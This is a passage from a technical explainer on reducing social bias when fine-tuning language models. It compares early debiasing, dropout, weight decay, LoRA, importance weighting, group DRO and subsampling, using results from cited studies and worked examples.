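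### Reducing bias before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues tested whether removing bias from a pre-trained model before fine-tuning makes the fine-tuned model less biased. They used SentDebias, which finds the direction in the model's representations that separates male from female words and subtracts it. This reduced the pre-trained model's pronoun bias, but the fine-tuned classifier's rate of recognising surgeons was still 1.3 times as high for men as for women. Even when they applied SentDebias at 50 times the normal strength, the pattern of gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the original. When they skipped pre-training altogether, the correlation was 0.93. For this task, the fine-tuning data were evidently enough to produce most of the pattern.

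Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, were more optimistic. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one hate-speech data set with a penalty for relying on group terms, then on a second without the penalty. One came from the social network Gab and the other from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The table shows the difference between each group term's false positive rate and the overall rate on template sentences, summed across group terms, so lower is better.

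| Training | Final task: Gab | Final task: Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Earlier task without the penalty, then final task | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Earlier task with the penalty, then final task | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final task only, with the penalty | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The benefit of early mitigation carried over to the final task, but most of the improvement also appeared when the earlier task had no penalty. Applying the penalty during the final task reduced bias far more, but it lowered the Gab classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed hate speech and false alarms, from 49.6 to 43.4. With early mitigation, the score was 49.9. Early mitigation may therefore suit developers who can't accept the lower score or don't have the group information to apply a penalty themselves.

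The strongest recent evidence for acting early comes from *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025). They used three models with 2 to 8 billion weights to predict employment, income and credit risk from personal records rewritten as sentences such as "sex is male. age is 27."

Before this task, they trained the models to unlearn stereotypes about gender and money. For questions such as "Who are wealthy?", they raised the loss on the stereotyped answer, lowered it on the opposite answer, and added a penalty of $(P(\text{men})-P(\text{women}))^2$ to keep the bias from reversing. Another term kept the model's other behaviour close to the original. On questions about poverty, the difference between Llama 3.1's probabilities for the two answers fell from 0.56 to 0.06, and its perplexity barely changed.

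They compared unlearning with CDA, which here meant copying each record with the sex changed. They also compared training a simple classifier on the frozen language model's representations with fine-tuning the model using LoRA. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B as the difference between women's and men's rates of positive predictions, averaged over three splits of the data.

| Task | Language model | Neither remedy | CDA | Unlearning | Both |
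|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Frozen | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| Income | Frozen | 0.302 | 0.291 | 0.299 | 0.288 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.303 | 0.306 |
| Credit risk | Frozen | 0.079 | 0.012 | 0.073 | 0.017 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.118 | 0.114 |

Arzaghi and colleagues report an improvement of up to 82%. That is the drop from 0.080 to 0.014 in the first row, which is for a frozen model and combines unlearning with CDA. In the fine-tuned classifiers for employment and income, unlearning alone reduced the difference by only 0.002 to 0.011 across the three models. For credit risk, it reduced the difference in the two smaller models but more than doubled it in Llama. The credit data set is small, so these results are less reliable.

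The income results also show a limit of CDA. Changing the recorded sex stops the model from using it to make predictions, but other entries, such as weekly working hours, can still differ between women and men. The measure counts any resulting difference in predictions as bias, even if the model doesn't use sex at all.

Early mitigation has some effect, but the evidence for a large effect comes from a frozen model. This makes sense because fine-tuning can rebuild an association that the developer has removed.

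### Relearning bias from the task data

Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) measured this relearning in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*. They first trained BERT on text balanced with CDA, which brought its StereoSet stereotype score to 53.2 (50 is ideal). They then fine-tuned it on three ordinary tasks, and the score rose to between 54.5 and 54.9.

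They also varied the task data, using up to 10,000 examples. Smaller data sets caused less relearning, and in nearly all cases the bias score was at least as high as the debiased model's. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the debiased model's score as an approximate lower limit on the bias after fine-tuning. The increases are small, though, and StereoSet measures only intrinsic bias.

Training BERT on balanced text before fine-tuning lowered the biography classifier's bias score from 0.018 to 0.013, but accuracy fell from 72.2% to 66.8%. The researchers had made 150 passes through the balanced text, which damaged the model's language ability. With 25 passes, accuracy was 70.8% and the bias score was 0.015.

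To limit relearning, Liu and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning that pulls parts of the model back towards their debiased values:

$$\frac{\gamma}{LK}\sum_{l,k}a_{lk}\,\|\theta_{lk}-\theta_{lk}^{\text{CDA}}\|^2$$

Here $\theta_{lk}$ are the weights of attention head $k$ in layer $l$, one of the units that determine how words influence each other. $L$ is the number of layers, $K$ is the number of heads in each, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor $a_{lk}$ is larger for heads that matter more to the task, and zero for heads in which CDA did not reduce bias. An ordinary L2 penalty would pull the weights towards zero instead.

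With this penalty, the biography classifier's bias score fell from 0.013 to 0.003, while its accuracy fell from 66.8% to 66.1%. The StereoSet score hardly changed, from 54.8 to 54.7, so it would not have shown the downstream improvement.

Jin and colleagues had less success with a similar penalty on the whole model. The penalty raised the bias score from 12.2 to 14.2 when Gab was the final task and left it almost unchanged for Stormfront. Liu and colleagues' choice of which heads to protect may explain the difference, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks and in how they reduced the original bias.

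### When balancing is likely to work

Deleting mentions of a group from the fine-tuning data is enough only if the pre-trained model has little relevant bias. A general bias score can miss the association that matters for a particular task. A more direct test is to fine-tune a copy of the model on data with every mention of the group removed, then try it on harmless sentences that name the group. If it flags them more often than similar sentences about other groups, deletion will not be enough, and the developer will need examples that contradict the association.

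Balancing needs to leave enough varied data, but balancing by deletion can discard most of a data set, as it did for Han and colleagues. Partial cleaning is also risky. In Steed and colleagues' experiments, a few comments mentioning a term like "gay" were enough for a model with random starting weights to show the same bias as the pre-trained one.

Balancing is more likely to reduce bias when it changes the association behind that bias. Görge and colleagues' swaps had their clearest effect on the test of gender and occupation, the association they had changed. Similarly, a classifier that mistakes descriptions of patient care for nursing needs more training biographies of surgeons, both men and women, that mention patient care, so that the phrase no longer predicts nursing. Equalising the numbers of male and female surgeons will not correct this error.

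## Setting dropout and weight decay, and what they cost rare words

Dropout and weight decay are tempting to adjust when a model is still biased after balancing, because changing them means editing only one or two numbers in a configuration file, while balancing requires word lists, counts and often new text. The effect of these settings depends on whether the developer updates the whole model or trains only an adapter, the small set of matrices that LoRA adds to the model.

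### The usual values

BERT has two dropout settings. Hidden dropout zeroes a random share of the numbers that each layer passes on. Attention dropout zeroes a random share of the attention weights, so some words briefly lose their influence on others. Both rates are 0.10 by default. Webster and colleagues tried rates of up to 0.20 to reduce gender bias. Meade and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia text, with dropout rates of 0.15 for its attention weights, layer outputs and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens).

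LoRA has its own dropout setting, which in the usual implementation zeroes part of the adapter's input. The frozen model still receives the full input, and its attention weights stay intact. Raising LoRA dropout therefore does not repeat Webster and colleagues' experiment.

Recent recipes keep adapter dropout low. Unsloth's *LoRA fine-tuning Hyperparameters Guide*, written for its fine-tuning library, sets it to 0 by default, calls it "not that useful", and suggests 0.1 for a model that overfits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a range of 0 to 0.1, and IBM's *Parameters for tuning foundation models* starts from 0.05. The research paper *TaRA* (2026) uses none, and the experiments in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) covered 0, 0.02 and 0.05. Weight decay ranges from 0 in *TaRA* to 0.1 in *Early Data Exposure*, and Unsloth recommends 0.01.

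Unsloth warns that adapter dropout may be unreliable in short training runs, and cites *ALLoRA* (2024), which compares a variant of LoRA with and without 5% dropout. Dropout gave higher accuracy in seven of 18 comparisons, each averaged over five runs, and never changed accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. These accuracy results don't show whether adapter dropout affects bias.

### Does dropout work by interrupting attention?

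Webster and colleagues suggested that dropout weakens bias by interrupting the attention that links words in a sentence. Suppose BERT has to fill the gap in "The nurse said that ___ was tired". Attention heads carry information about "nurse" to the gap. If dropout cuts those links at one training step, BERT has to predict the pronoun from the other words, so that step does little to strengthen the association between "nurse" and "she".

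How often attention dropout removes an association depends on how many heads carry it. In a rough calculation, if one head carries the association, a dropout rate of 0.15 removes it at 15% of steps. If five heads carry it, the same rate drops at least one of them at 56% of steps (41% at the default rate of 0.10), but drops all five less than once in 10,000 steps, so the model can nearly always recover the association from the remaining heads.

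The hypothesis also needs a reason why dropout would weaken gendered links more than useful ones, since it is just as likely to cut the link between "nurse" and "hospital". Dropout might still affect stereotypes more if they are weaker or depend on fewer attention heads, but nobody has shown that either is true.

Webster and colleagues' measures of bias mostly improved, but their experiment can't show what caused the improvement. They raised attention and hidden dropout together, so either could have been responsible. They also compared the result with the public BERT model, which had not had the extra 100,000 steps of training. Their search included a run at the default dropout rates, which would have been the right control, but they published only the best combination. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) nevertheless credits them with showing that dropout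 prevents undesirable associations by interfering with attention. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) describes a later trial of the same two settings in Maltese models.

A better test would need four runs with the same extra training: one at the default rates, one with higher attention dropout, one with higher hidden dropout, and one with both. If the hypothesis is right, attention dropout alone should produce most of the improvement. Researchers could also cut only the links between group terms and professions, and compare the result with cutting an equal number of other links. They could also check whether harmless associations of similar strength weaken just as much, which would mean that dropout is simply making the model forget.

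### Word dropout

Word dropout removes words from the fine-tuning text instead of switching off parts of the network. *Debiasing Pre-Trained Sentence Encoders With WordDropouts on Fine-Tuning Data* proposes selectively removing words that correlate strongly with words linked to social bias. This reduced bias more than a leading rival method on two of three tasks while keeping accuracy high.

The method works best when a proxy word duplicates information another word provides. Suppose a classifier has to tell software engineers from teachers, and every biography that mentions programming also mentions rugby. If 80% of these biographies are of software engineers, the weights for the two words must add up to $\ln 4 = 1.39$, but any split fits the data. A model that divided the weight equally would give someone who mentioned only rugby a 67% chance of being a software engineer.

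If the developer deletes "rugby" from half of the biographies, the model has to predict 80% both from "programming" alone and from the two words together. It can do this only by giving "programming" the whole weight of 1.39 and "rugby" none.

Deleting an unwanted word only some of the time doesn't help when that word is the only clue. If a developer deletes "nurse" from half of the nurse sentences in corpus B, 80% of the sentences that still contain it have "she", so the best estimate of the probability of "she" given "nurse" is still 0.80. Ordinary dropout weakened the association in the earlier one-weight example because it enlarged the surviving inputs during training, and deleting words does not enlarge them. Masking every occurrence, as Panda and colleagues did with group terms and their proxies, prevents the model from learning the association from the fine-tuning text, but it can leave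 in place an association the model learned earlier.

### What weight decay pulls towards

In full fine-tuning, weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, so it weakens whatever the model learned in pre-training, including its stereotypes. The pull is very weak at typical settings. With learning rate $\alpha$ and weight decay $\lambda$, a weight that the data do not reinforce keeps a share $(1-\alpha\lambda)^T$ of its value after $T$ steps. The table shows how much of its value such a weight loses over 3,000 steps at a constant learning rate.

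| Training method | Learning rate | Weight decay | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 0.06% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.6% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 6% |

A developer who raises weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 in a short run is therefore unlikely to see much change in bias. There may be other reasons to use weight decay. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that it plays a different role in modern networks from the regularising one described in classical theory.

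With LoRA, weight decay instead pulls the model toward its original weights. The adapted weight matrix is $W_0 + \frac{a}{r}BA$, where $W_0$ is the frozen original, $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's matrices, $r$ is their rank, and $a$ is a scaling factor. Weight decay acts only on $A$ and $B$, so as they shrink to zero, the model returns to $W_0$ and all the biases of the original model.

A developer can produce the same pull in full fine-tuning with a penalty on the distance from the starting weights. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, describe the standard version, called L2-SP:

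$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda'}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

Here $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$ is the ordinary loss, and $\theta$ and $\theta_0$ denote the current and pre-trained weights. Setting $\theta_0$ to zero gives an ordinary L2 penalty.

The one-weight model from the earlier section shows the difference. Suppose the pre-trained model predicts "she" for a nurse with probability 0.90, and the developer fine-tunes it with a penalty strength of 0.1 until the loss stops falling.

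| Fine-tuning data | No penalty | Pull towards zero | Pull towards the pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 50% "she" for nurses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Corpus B, 80% "she" for nurses | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Pulling weights towards the pre-trained model partly undoes the balancing in the first row and makes the model more biased than its fine-tuning data in the second. It helps when the starting model is less biased than that data, which is why Liu and colleagues pulled weights towards their debiased values.

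Tian and colleagues found that a strong L2-SP penalty stops every layer from fitting the new data, while a weak one constrains the model too little. Their alternative penalises a layer only when the next gradient step would move it back towards its starting point. They treat this as a sign that the layer's changes have not consistently reduced the loss. They tested the method on accuracy and robustness, so its effect on social bias is unknown.

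Unsloth suggests halving the adapter's scaling factor after training to reduce overfitting, but this also moves the model back towards its original biases. If fine-tuning on balanced data had lowered the prediction for a nurse from 0.90 to 0.50, halving the change in the weight would raise it to 0.75.

### Whether LoRA itself preserves bias

LoRA constrains fine-tuning even without dropout or weight decay, because the adapter can make only low-rank changes to the weights. In *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) tested whether this constraint preserves the original model's bias. They collected toxic or stereotyped completions from Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B, generated harmless replacements, and fine-tuned the models on the replacements. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful behaviour. LoRA models with low ranks kept most of it, while those with higher ranks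 behaved more like the fully fine-tuned models.

Das and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews and other sentences after shrinking one group of examples. Lower ranks produced larger accuracy gaps between the smaller and larger groups. The two data sets do not record the writers' social groups, so this result is only indirect evidence about social bias.

*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) makes a wider comparison and reaches the opposite conclusion. Across language and vision models with 86 million to 7 billion weights, subgroups did not consistently fare worse with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and LoRA's rank had little effect. In some cases where LoRA did increase unfairness, the increase disappeared with a stronger pre-trained model.

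The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement, because LoRA usually needs a higher one than full fine-tuning. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes an experiment on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The data favoured answers with a gender-coded feature. LoRA, at ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, amplified this preference to 0.95 and 0.99 on two measures, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for full fine-tuning. The experiment used one seed and a model with half a billion weights. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) recommends tuning the learning rate before other LoRA settings, and a developer should tune it before concluding that an adapter preserves or resists bias.

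Adapters can also move a model away from its original bias. *PRIDE* (2025) trained rank-8 adapters, with dropout of 0.1, on 3.1 million sentences of news about queer people. Scores for bias against LGBTQIA+ people fell for nearly every identity tested. The adapters contained only about 0.04% of the model's weights, so even a small adapter can reduce bias.

### Early stopping and frozen layers

Early stopping ends training when validation loss stops improving. Unsloth recommends one to three passes through the data for most instruction datasets. Stopping early limits how much bias the model picks up when the fine-tuning data are more skewed than the pre-trained model, but it can leave the model's existing bias only partly corrected when the data are balanced.

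Even with skewed data, there may be no good point at which to stop training, because bias and accuracy can rise together, as they did in Webster and colleagues' sentence-similarity task. *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024) compares one and three passes of fine-tuning on text rewritten in gender-neutral language. On one measure, GPT-2 was least biased after one pass and RoBERTa after three, while fine-tuning made Phi-1.5 more biased. A developer should therefore save several versions during training and score each for bias as well as validation loss.

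Freezing layers fixes their weights at the pre-trained values, so neither the task data nor weight decay can change them. This is more useful after a developer has reduced the model's bias, because freezing an untreated model would preserve the associations that the developer wants to remove. Webster and colleagues froze increasing numbers of the 24 layers in a BERT model that they had already treated with dropout. With 16 layers frozen during fine-tuning, the model's gendered correlations were low and its accuracy was still good. Freezing more layers lowered the correlations further, but accuracy gradually fell.

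### Weight decay and rare words

In the one-weight model, an L2 penalty weakened associations with rare words the most. The main evidence on weight decay and rare words in real language models comes from *The Fair Language Model Paradox*. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero trained four models with 270 million to 3 billion weights on film reviews. They used AdamW for 10,000 steps, with weight decay between 0 and 2 and five random seeds for each setting.

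They calculated the training loss in two ways. The ordinary average counts every occurrence, so common tokens dominate it. The token-balanced average takes the mean loss for each token type and then averages those means, giving every type equal weight.

| Weight decay | Average loss | Token-balanced loss | Accuracy per token type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
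| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

As weight decay rose from 0 to 1, the average loss increased by a third, while the token-balanced loss more than doubled. The probability the model typically gave the correct token fell from 95% to 93% on the ordinary average and from 94% to 85% on the balanced one, though the model still ranked the correct token first almost as often as before. At a weight decay of 0.1, a more typical setting for fine-tuning, the balanced loss rose by only 0.004.

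Pinto and colleagues also analysed a simplified model with penalties on both the output weights and the internal representations. If both penalties have strength $\lambda'$, the model ignores any token that occurs no more than about $(\lambda' N)^2$ times in a corpus of $N$ tokens. With a million tokens and a strength of 0.00001, the threshold is 100 occurrences. Doubling the strength raises it to 400. In real networks, training can't set each representation freely, so these thresholds illustrate the effect but do not predict it for a particular model.

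The experiment has three limits as evidence about social bias. It measured training loss, which any regulariser that prevents memorisation will raise, especially for words the model has seen only a few times, so the results don't show that the models predicted rare words worse in new text. The researchers also built a new vocabulary from the reviews, which suggests they trained the models from scratch instead of fine-tuning them. Finally, they compared rare tokens with common ones and did not test group terms. "Woman" and "he" are common in most data sets, but "Rohingya" may occur only a few times, or the tokeniser may split it into pieces that also occur in other words.

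Later work has examined why models predict rare tokens poorly, but not the consequences for social groups. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites the weight-decay result among other findings about token frequency. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) shows that the optimizer can cause the problem even without weight decay. In a small model of an artificial language, Adam gave rare tokens less probability than their frequency justified, and AdamW underestimated them slightly less. Raising $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.999, which averages past squared gradients over a longer period, almost eliminated the problem. A developer who finds high loss on rare group terms should check $\beta_2$ as well as weight decay.

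Tokens that never occur in training are an extreme case. In an experiment from *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026), the input embeddings of 500 unseen tokens shrank to 41% of their original size in 3,000 steps, exactly as the decay formula predicts. The learning rate was 0.003, far higher than in most fine-tuning. Either removing weight decay from the embeddings or using the same weights for input and output prevented the shrinkage. Ordinary LoRA training usually freezes the embeddings, so they don't shrink.

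A developer can test the effect of weight decay on a particular group by fine-tuning with values of 0 and 0.1, using several seeds for each, and comparing held-out loss on sentences that mention that group. The comparison should include similar sentences about a more common group.

### Signs of too much regularisation

The clearest warning of damage is a rising loss on text about a smaller group while the overall loss stays level. Task accuracy also needs to be broken down by group. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on a model fine-tuned with LoRA to identify the gender of members of the European Parliament. Its overall accuracy fell only from 63.6% to 61.8%, but its F1 score for women dropped from 44.9 to 32.1, while the score for men rose from 72.8 to 75.3. The experiment shows that overall accuracy may barely reflect a large drop for one group,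 though it doesn't show that regularisation caused this one.

An adapter may be too constrained for the task if its training loss levels off well above that of full fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends a higher rank in that case. The developer should also try less dropout or weight decay, because a model that has barely learned from balanced data will keep most of its original bias.

A bias score may improve because regularisation has damaged the model, and the icat score can help to detect this. If stronger dropout lowers a model's StereoSet stereotype score from 60 to 54 but also lowers its language modelling score from 85 to 70, icat falls from 68 to 64.4. Testing harmless associations helps to identify the cause. If the model has become less certain both that nurses are women and that they work in hospitals, the developer should reduce the regularisation and measure both associations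 again.

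## Combining reweighted data with regularisation

Importance weighting makes each example from the smaller group count for more in the training loss, which balances a data set without changing its text. How well it works depends on how the developer regularises the model, so it makes sense to choose the weighting and the regularisation together.

### The weighted loss

For $N$ examples from $M$ groups, the weighted loss is

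$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}k_{g(i)}\,\ell_i,\qquad k_g=\frac{N}{M\,n_g}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $g(i)$ is its group, and $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. The importance weights $k_g$, which the developer fixes before training, are separate from the model's weights.

Suppose a data set has 900 biographies of men and 100 of women. Each man's biography gets an importance weight of 0.56 and each woman's gets 5. If the average loss is 0.20 for men and 0.80 for women, the ordinary loss is 0.26 and the weighted loss is 0.50. Now suppose a change to the model would lower the women's loss by 0.30 and raise the men's by 0.05. The ordinary loss would rise by 0.015 but the weighted loss would fall by 0.125, so training would make the change only if it used the weighted loss.

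Weighting whole groups corrects only frequency skew. Correcting association skew requires a weight for each combination of group and label or context. In corpus B, 80 of 100 nurse sentences have "she". Weighting those sentences by 0.625 and the 20 with "he" by 2.5 would bring the one-weight model's prediction to 0.50. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) describes the use of weighting in models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters that learn to detect nine kinds of bias.

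Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that giving the smaller group's examples more weight is equivalent to drawing them more often (resampling) if every training step uses the whole data set. Real training uses small batches, where the two methods differ. If 10% of the biographies are about women, 43% of random batches of eight contain none of them, and weighting counts each woman's biography in the other batches five times. Resampling puts about four in each batch on average, which makes the updates steadier.

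In translation experiments with far less Romanian than Czech text, Li and colleagues found that models learned the rarer language faster with resampling than with weighting. But heavy resampling could make a model overfit the rarer language before it had finished learning the common one, so they began with heavy resampling and later returned to the natural proportions. That schedule is risky for reducing social bias, because returning to the natural proportions brings back the skew.

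### Why the effect fades

Byrd and Lipton trained an image classifier on 5,000 photographs each of cats and dogs, with importance weights between the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the models assigned more images to the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images classified as dogs no longer clearly varied with the weights.

They found the same fading in text when they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, but developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. The experiment therefore doesn't show that weighting is useless in an ordinary fine-tuning run. They also weighted labels rather than social groups.

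Byrd and Lipton tested regularisation only on images and artificial data. An L2 penalty of 0.001 restored some of the effect of the importance weights, while 50% dropout did not.

For example, suppose that a model with one input $x$ has to separate a class A example at $x=-1$ from a class B example at $x=+1$, and that the class B example has an importance weight of $k$. The model's log odds for class B are $wx+b$, so its decision boundary is at $x=-b/w$.

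1. Early in training, the larger importance weight pushes the boundary towards class A, so the model assigns more new examples to class B.
2. Once the model classifies both examples correctly, no finite value of $w$ is best, as in the earlier case of a corpus without exceptions, so training keeps increasing $w$.
3. For a large $w$, the best value of $b$ is about $\frac{1}{2}\ln k$, which doesn't grow with $w$.
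4. The boundary is therefore about $\frac{\ln k}{2w}$ from the midpoint, and this distance shrinks towards zero as $w$ grows.

| Model weight $w$ | Distance from midpoint, $k=4$ | Distance from midpoint, $k=256$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

An L2 penalty stops $w$ from growing indefinitely. If it holds $w$ at 5, an importance weight of 256 keeps the boundary 0.57 from the midpoint however long training lasts. Early stopping also keeps the boundary away from the midpoint, because it ends training while $w$ is still small. Dropout doesn't penalise large weights, so $w$ keeps growing and the boundary still approaches the midpoint.

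Byrd and Lipton pointed out that with an L2 penalty, the effect of an importance weight depends on the strength of the penalty. A weight of 5 no longer means that an example counts five times as much in the finished model, so the developer has to tune the weights and the penalty together.

Xu and colleagues proved that when a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, importance weights change how fast training approaches its final decision boundary but not where that boundary lies. After $t$ steps, the remaining distance is roughly proportional to $1/\log t$, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) also describes this slow approach and notes that weighting can speed up early training.

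Weighting the examples has a permanent effect if the model can't fit them all. This is usually the case when fine-tuning on next-word prediction, because many different words can follow the same text and a few passes leave the loss well above zero. The weights are most likely to lose their effect in a large classifier trained for many passes on a small data set.

### A replication with an awkward condition

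*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the original study's image and artificial-data experiments but included no text data. With equal numbers of cats and dogs and weights from 128:1 to 1:128, the effect of weighting disappeared after about 230 passes through the training data. As in the original study, an L2 penalty restored part of the effect but dropout did not.

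The L2 result held only when the training data were balanced. Vo also removed photographs to create class ratios of up to 16:1, then weighted the rarer class more heavily to match. Neither the weights nor the L2 penalty made a visible difference. This is awkward because developers use importance weights when their data are unbalanced.

Vo suggested that differences in the total number of photographs might explain the result and called for more experiments. The penalty may also have been too weak, since its strength was 0.001 throughout. Each setting had only three runs.

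### Training on the worst-performing group

Fixed importance weights depend on group size, but the smallest group isn't always the one with the highest loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g(i)=g}\ell_i(\theta)$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made this practical for large networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, multiplies it by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$ each time it computes that group's loss $\ell_g$, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.8. With $\eta=0.1$, one update of both groups gives weights of 0.485 and 0.515. After 50 updates with the same losses, the weights would be 0.05 and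 0.95. In practice, the larger weight leads training to lower the second group's loss, so its weight stops growing.

Sagawa and colleagues defined each group by a label and another feature. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model had to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. In MultiNLI, BERT had to decide whether one sentence contradicted another, followed from it or did neither. Words like "never" are common in contradictions, so a model can learn to rely on them. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

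| Task | Regularisation | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (text) | Standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| | Early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |
| CelebA (images) | Standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| | Strong L2 penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| | Early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

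With standard regularisation, group DRO barely helped on these tasks. The models had fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, so no group had a high training loss for group DRO to reduce. The models did badly on the rare groups only when tested on new examples. Stronger regularisation prevented a perfect fit, so some training errors remained, and group DRO spread them more evenly across groups.

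In CelebA, a strong L2 penalty without group DRO raised average accuracy by one percentage point but lowered accuracy for the worst group, which was rare, from 41.1% to 37.8%. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop.

The best regulariser also differed between images and text. An L2 penalty 1,000 times the usual strength worked for CelebA. A stronger penalty did not help BERT, but early stopping did. Even with its default dropout, BERT had fitted nearly all its training data.

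Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary importance weighting gave lower worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI than training without weights (64.8% compared with 66.4%), even after they tuned the L2 penalty and the stopping point. They suggest that the weights overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

### Subsampling instead of weighting

Subsampling deletes examples until every group is the same size. Unlike weighting, it can move the final boundary even when the model fits every example, because it removes some of the examples that determine that boundary. Byrd and Lipton found that deleting images changed their classifiers' predictions, while weighting did not.

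In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the methods on two text and two image data sets. They ran each method five times with each of 50 combinations of settings. On CivilComments, one of the text data sets, BERT has to detect toxic comments. Of the training comments that mentioned an identity group, 16.4% were toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. Subsampling every combination of toxicity label and identity mention to the size of the smallest would leave about 51,000 of the 269,000 comments.

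The table gives accuracy for the worst group in per cent. The reweighting method changed how often the model saw each group. The column headed "Weak regularisation" shows how much the average across the four data sets changed when training used no early stopping and almost no weight decay.

| Method | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average of four | Weak regularisation | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
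| Ordinary training | 61.3 | 67.6 | 73.5 | −9.4 points | 39 |
| Reweighting groups | 72.0 | 69.6 | 78.4 | −12.0 points | 33 |
| Subsampling groups | 71.8 | 68.9 | 78.8 | −1.5 points | 5 |
| Group DRO | 69.9 | 78.0 | 80.5 | −10.3 points | 39 |

Subsampling matched reweighting while needing far less computation and regularisation. Group DRO had a clear advantage only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that because negation words appeared in only a small part of the data, forcing exact balance discarded or neglected too many useful examples, while group DRO could adjust its weights more gently.

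*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that making image classifiers larger increased error on the worst-performing group when they were trained with reweighting, but reduced it when they were trained with subsampling. On CelebA, worst-group error was 15.1% for a large model with subsampling and 25.6% for a small model with reweighting.

Deleting examples to balance only the labels can reduce the worst group's accuracy, as it did on CivilComments, where accuracy fell from 61.3% to 51.2%. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen. Suppose that a data set has 900 harmless comments and 100 toxic ones, and that 20 of the harmless ones mention Muslims. Randomly deleting all but 100 of the harmless comments leaves about two that mention Muslims, too few to teach the model that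 such comments can be harmless.

LaBonte and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments for much longer than usual, balancing the labels by weighting or resampling. Balancing at first improved accuracy for the worst group, but that accuracy then collapsed to about the level reached without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few examples that were repeated or given large weights. Stopping training early, at a well-chosen point, seemed to prevent it.

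Their alternative was to delete only part of the larger class, then balance the classes by resampling the smaller one. For instance, with 800 harmless and 100 toxic comments, a developer could keep 300 of the harmless ones and draw each toxic comment three times as often. On CivilComments, this combination did better than deletion, resampling or weighting alone.

### Later uses in language models

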